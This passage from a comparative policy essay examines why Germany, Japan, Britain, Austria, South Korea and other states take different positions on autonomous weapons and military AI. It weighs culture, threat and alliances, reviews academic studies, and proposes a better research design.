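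| Manpower | No clear evidence | Right about Japan; little sign of it in Germany | Japan cites labor savings; Germany supports limits despite its shortage | Threat, for Japan's uncrewed systems |

Threat best predicts what the three countries buy, and alliance best predicts their positions at the UN, but neither predicts every outcome well. Some correct predictions are also less impressive than they look, because several explanations predict the same outcome. Japan's coastal drones, for example, fit its defensive tradition, its fear of a Chinese fleet, its alliance with the United States and its shortage of sailors, so buying them is weak evidence for any one of these causes. Wrong predictions are more informative, because a cause that predicted the wrong outcome can't have decided it alone.

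### Why Germany and Japan took different sides

Partners and geography explain much of why Germany was willing to call for negotiations before the great powers were ready and Japan was not.

In October 2026 the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without these countries would bind Japan but leave its neighbors' weapons unregulated, so Japan's demand for "effective rules" makes sense. South Korea, the neighbor most like Japan, had also not joined the 2025 call.

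Germany faces the same problem with Russia, but a treaty among the countries that signed the call would cover its neighbors France, Belgium, Denmark and Austria, as well as several armies that expect to fight beside the Bundeswehr. Common rules are useful to forces that share operations and equipment, even if the enemy ignores them. Japan would get no such benefit from a treaty without the United States, its main military partner.

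The political consequences also differed. By signing, Germany joined France and half of the EU, and it could expect the United States and Russia to block a treaty anyway. German support has become more cautious as the decision has come closer. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The seven included Austria and Belgium, but not Germany or France.

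Worsening security helps explain why Japan is less willing than it was in 1997 to join a weapons treaty without the great powers. Japan gave up antipersonnel mines even though they could have helped defend its beaches, but China's navy was far weaker then. Today Japan is counting on its coastal drones, which a strict treaty could affect. Germany's security has worsened too, but it has partners who want such a treaty, while Japan has few.

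This explanation is an inference from interests and timing, and diplomats may have had other reasons. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed state representatives confidentially. They found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention, so the debate makes the choice look more like a simple yes or no to a treaty than it is. Germany's list of options in 2026 suggests this is true of Germany.

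### Does culture shape how a country reacts to danger?

Those who favor strategic culture as an explanation can accept most of this. Their best argument is that threat determines when a country acts and culture determines how. Russia's invasion of Ukraine alarmed Germany and Japan at the same time, but Germany responded through law and agreements with partners, while Japan presented its buildup as purely defensive and asked for rules that every major power could accept.

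Strategic culture is a fairly convincing explanation for Germany's policy at the UN, where it has sought common rules since 2017, both before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Germany's preference for acting with others is much older. France's identical position shows that other motives can produce the same policy, but not that they did so in Germany. The preference for acting with others looks weaker in domestic decisions, since parliament's conditions for the loitering munitions were about money and testing.

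The cultural explanation is harder to accept for Japan. An island that fears an invasion fleet would buy coastal defenses whatever its history, so the defensive purpose of Japan's drones is weak evidence for culture. Japan has not always insisted on consensus in arms control either, since it joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which both bypassed the CCW's consensus rule. Anyone who attributes Japan's current insistence on consensus to culture has to explain why the same culture did not lead it to insist on consensus then.

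The shortage of soldiers offers better evidence. Germany could respond to it with a new form of military service partly because conscription had been part of its postwar settlement. Conscription was never part of Japan's, and Japanese governments have long held that the constitution forbids it. Japan therefore has one option fewer than Germany when volunteers run short, which makes machines more attractive. Its smaller generations would push it toward automation anyway, but the inherited rule against compelling people to serve probably makes it readier to automate its forces, the reverse of what most people expect from antimilitarism.

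## Does the pattern hold in other countries?

Japan and Germany differ in their neighbors and allies as well as in their antimilitarism, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of culture. Some other countries offer cleaner comparisons. Britain is about as rich as Germany. Austria shares much of Germany's past but belongs to no military alliance. South Korea shares Japan's ally and many of its security concerns but has no equivalent of Article 9.

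### Germany and Britain

Some rich countries have done little to develop military AI, although realist theories, which explain policy by power and threat, imply that every country able to afford it will do so. *Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, Kai Pascal Beerlink's master's thesis at the University of Tartu, examines this discrepancy. Beerlink chose Germany and Britain because they are similar in the material conditions that realists stress but talk about military AI very differently.

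To describe this talk, Beerlink used a model by the Danish scholar Ole Wæver, in which deep, slow-changing ideas limit what people can plausibly say about a policy. The deep ideas here were strategic culture and "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that technology should bring. Beerlink judged each country's practice by its number of military AI applications, expert assessments, and its specific instructions, policies and doctrines. Germany combined cautious talk with limited practice, while Britain was enthusiastic and its practice was extensive. Beerlink concluded that ideas explain the difference better than realism does.

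Counting policies and doctrines as practice weakens this conclusion. Defense ministries write these texts, so the comparison is partly between a ministry's statements and other statements by the same ministry. Britain and Germany are also less alike than the design requires. Britain has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and closer ties to the American armed forces, and any of these could make military AI more useful to it.

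British and German diplomacy has mostly followed the pattern since Beerlink finished the thesis in June 2023. Gerald Mako's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the British position as very close to the American one. British diplomats speak of "context-appropriate" human involvement and consider existing law adequate, and Britain stayed out of the 2025 call for negotiations that Germany joined. Mako counts close cooperation with American forces as part of British strategic culture, but it could also be evidence for the alliance explanation, so the British case can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

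German purchases fit the thesis less well. Germany has since ordered loitering munitions and sharply raised its defense budget. Its new standard of "context-dependent human control" is also hard to tell apart from the British phrase. Beerlink's explanation would still hold if German talk about military AI became less cautious before the purchases, but the change would need to have occurred between mid-2023 and early 2026. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a simpler explanation, and the kind of outside pressure Beerlink considered less important than ideas.

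British enthusiasm for military AI seems to come mainly from the government and the armed forces. The British public gave military AI the lowest ratings of the nine countries in the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

### France and Germany behind one proposal

France's agreement with Germany at the UN complicates a cultural explanation of German policy, though Badell and Schmitt (2022) found in *Contested views* that the two countries' early agreement was shallower than it looked.

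One study examined why the EU, which needs unanimity in foreign policy, had no common position on autonomous weapons at the UN talks from 2013 to 2020. It drew on interviews with four representatives of EU member states, two EU officials and one UN official. Member states agreed that international humanitarian law applies and that people must keep control, but they disagreed about whether to put this into a treaty. Some did not want the EU to speak for them at all. Austria opposed a joint EU commentary in 2020, and several interviewees thought an EU label would create mistrust among countries in other regions.

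In 2017, France and Germany jointly proposed a political declaration. France regarded it as the end of the process, while the German government called it a "major step" toward binding rules. By 2020, Germany was coordinating with eight countries that favored a ban, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico. France declined an invitation to join them.

Badell and Schmitt link the difference to who took part in the domestic debate. The German government funded an international panel of experts on autonomous weapons and hosted conferences. In France, the defense ministry led the debate without campaign groups, though the evidence for this is a single interview. *Not smart enough*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly places the two countries at opposite ends of the European range in 2019, with France treating AI as part of geopolitical competition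 and Germany as an economic and social matter.

This supports the cultural explanation, because France could sign the same paper as Germany while wanting less from it. But the gap did not last, as France helped write the two-tier proposal in 2022 and joined the call for negotiations in 2025, while German diplomats became vaguer about what they wanted.

Badell and Schmitt had suggested that chairing the CCW's 2021 Review Conference might change France's position, since a chair has to work toward a compromise. If they were right, France shifted because of an ordinary diplomatic incentive, and culture and threat had little to do with it.

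### Austria and the freedom to lead

Austria has gone further than Germany. According to Badell and Schmitt, it is the only EU member that supported the campaign for a ban from the beginning. It also put forward the General Assembly's 2024 resolution with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

Badell and Schmitt attribute this to Austria's image of itself as a good international citizen, whose diplomats have started or promoted most disarmament agreements. This is plausible but partly circular, because some of the evidence for the self-image is the same kind of behavior the self-image is supposed to explain.

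Other explanations lead to the same prediction. Austria has been neutral since 1955, so it has no ally to offend. Most of its neighbors belong to NATO, its armed forces are small, and a treaty would ban few weapons that it was likely to build. The comparison with Germany best fits the alliance explanation, since the two countries share a language and the memory of the Nazi state, but Austria, outside NATO, has been freer to lead.

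Belgium is a problem for that explanation. It hosts NATO's headquarters but has worked closely with Austria for years. Badell and Schmitt think campaigners influenced policy more in Belgium than in any other EU country, and note that the Belgian parliament asked the government in 2018 to work for a binding ban. An alliance evidently leaves its members some choice, and organized pressure at home can affect what they choose. Evidence of such pressure was much harder to find in Japan.

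### Neighbors of Russia

Fifteen countries abstained when the General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution. Human Rights Watch lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among them. These six all have reason to fear Russia, which may be why they abstained. Human Rights Watch also says that many of the 15 have invested heavily in military AI, which is another possible reason.

Finland did not abstain, although it has a longer border with Russia than any of these six countries except Ukraine. Like Germany, it has called for negotiations. By early 2026, Finland and Estonia had both left the landmine treaty because of Russia, but the same threat did not lead them to the same decision on AI weapons.

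Their histories may explain this. Finland worked to keep good relations with both sides during the Cold War and stayed outside military alliances until 2023, while Estonia spent almost half a century under Soviet rule. The comparison is some of the better evidence outside Germany that culture matters, because the two countries face the same danger. However, Finland has a much larger army, so it may have less need for machines that replace soldiers.

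### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both depend on an alliance with the United States, face North Korean missiles, and have a shrinking supply of recruits. But their traditions differ greatly, since South Korea never had an antimilitarist settlement like Japan's.

In November 2018 South Korea, Russia, Israel and the United States indicated that they would not support negotiations for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*. Japan did not join them, so its antimilitarist tradition may have made it a little more accommodating. But South Korea and Japan wrote the 2023 draft articles with the United States and other partners, and neither joined the call for negotiations in 2025. South Korea reached nearly the same position as Japan without Japan's antimilitarism, so antimilitarism is probably not the main reason for Japan's position.

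Japan joined the older treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but South Korea stayed out, citing the threat from North Korea. Their positions were further apart when the threats they faced differed more, and moved closer as Japan's security worsened. This supports threat as an explanation, but autonomous weapons also differ from landmines in that both governments hope such machines can make up for a shortage of recruits.

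### The United States, Russia and China

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne compare the United States, Russia and China, which can each build almost any military AI system they want. They see early signs that the three countries differ in how they develop the technology and use it in operations.

Positions at the UN are a poor test of this claim because they concern treaties, not how armed forces fight. The three powers look more alike at the UN, since the United States and Russia oppose a treaty and China abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. Their political traditions have little in common, so the more likely reason for their shared reluctance is that each has a lot to lose from strict limits.

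Farrell and Payne also expect that groups of countries and scientific communities may come to agree on which uses of military AI are appropriate and effective. Such agreement would reduce national differences, even if national culture had mattered at first. The similarities between Japanese and American review procedures could be an early example.

AI might also change strategic culture. An army that has used loitering munitions for 20 years may regard them as normal. A researcher who measured its beliefs only then could wrongly conclude that those beliefs led the army to adopt the weapons, when they came from using them.

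### Studies of more countries

*Welcoming the "Killer Robot"* (2024), Carmen Harrison Montoya's honors thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, examines why some countries want to ban autonomous weapons and others do not. It compares the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt on their humanitarian beliefs, whether they are democracies, and whether they could soon build such weapons. Harrison Montoya found the three explanations "equally true".

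Five countries are probably too few to settle which of the three explanations is best, but the cases suggest that democracy is the weakest. Brazil is a democracy and Egypt is not, but both have called for a ban. The United States and Russia also have different political systems, and both oppose one. The two pairs differ much more clearly in their ability to build the weapons.

In his master's thesis, *Taking the 'human' out of humanitarian*, Neth (2019) instead divided countries into those that see world politics as a struggle for power and those that trust in cooperation. He expected the first group to interpret international humanitarian law (IHL) more loosely, but could not confirm this after examining Austria, Cuba, Australia and Israel.

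Such theses provide useful case material and designs to improve on, but they can't settle the question. Usually one student chooses the countries, reads the documents and decides what counts as "cautious" or "humanitarian", already knowing which policy needs explaining. The choice of countries also strongly affects the answer. Beerlink compared two countries with similar means, so ideas were likely to look decisive. Harrison Montoya's five countries differ in so many ways that there is some support for almost any explanation.

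At least one larger statistical study, Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), analyzed national positions on a preventive ban at a time when about 30 countries supported one. Countries with more money and technology were less likely to support a ban. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than regimes that mix features of the two. Countries with a strong humanitarian orientation and those deeply involved in certain arms control agreements were more likely to. Rosendorf argues that governments prefer to ban a new weapon in advance when they lack the means or the incentive to develop it.

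The study supports capability as an explanation more firmly than the five-country thesis could, and it suggests that humanitarian habits matter too. It is less helpful on Germany and Japan, because neither was among the 30 supporters of a ban and so both fall in the same group. They also look similar on most of the causes Rosendorf examined, since both are rich, technologically advanced and members of many arms control treaties. A difference between them must come from something else, such as their partners or neighbors.

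### How to design a better test

A new study would need a measure of policy on which countries differ. General Assembly votes are easy to count but not very informative. In 2024, 90 percent of the countries that took part voted in favor, including Japan, Germany and the United States, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Signatures on the 2025 call for negotiations are more useful because they separate Germany from Japan.

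Researchers could also score diplomats' statements. In an earlier thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'*, Rosendorf estimated countries' preferences from the content of their statements and predicted a mildly binding compromise, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. The prediction assumed that the country with the middle position would determine the outcome, an assumption that suits a majority vote better than the CCW's custom of consensus. The scoring method could still capture small changes, such as Germany's retreat from the word "negotiate".

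Purchases need to be measured separately from support for new rules, since Germany has bought weapons quickly while supporting such rules. A reasonable start would be to compare the dates of a country's first orders for loitering munitions and for maintenance software.

The measure of culture should predate the UN talks, which began in 2014. The World Values Survey, for example, has asked people since the 1980s whether they would fight for their country. That question is only a rough guide to strategic culture, because someone might defend their own town but oppose every war abroad. Old parliamentary debates could supplement it, if the people scoring them do not know which weapons each country later bought.

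Even a careful study would have few cases. Perhaps 40 countries can afford advanced military AI, and many of them coordinate their policies, so the 16 NATO members that signed the 2025 call did not make 16 independent decisions. Following each country from 2014 onward would help, because Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine alarmed many of them at once and their responses can be compared. If antimilitarism matters, countries with the strongest antimilitarist beliefs before 2014 should have taken longer after the invasion to order armed systems than less antimilitarist countries that were equally rich and equally close to Russia.
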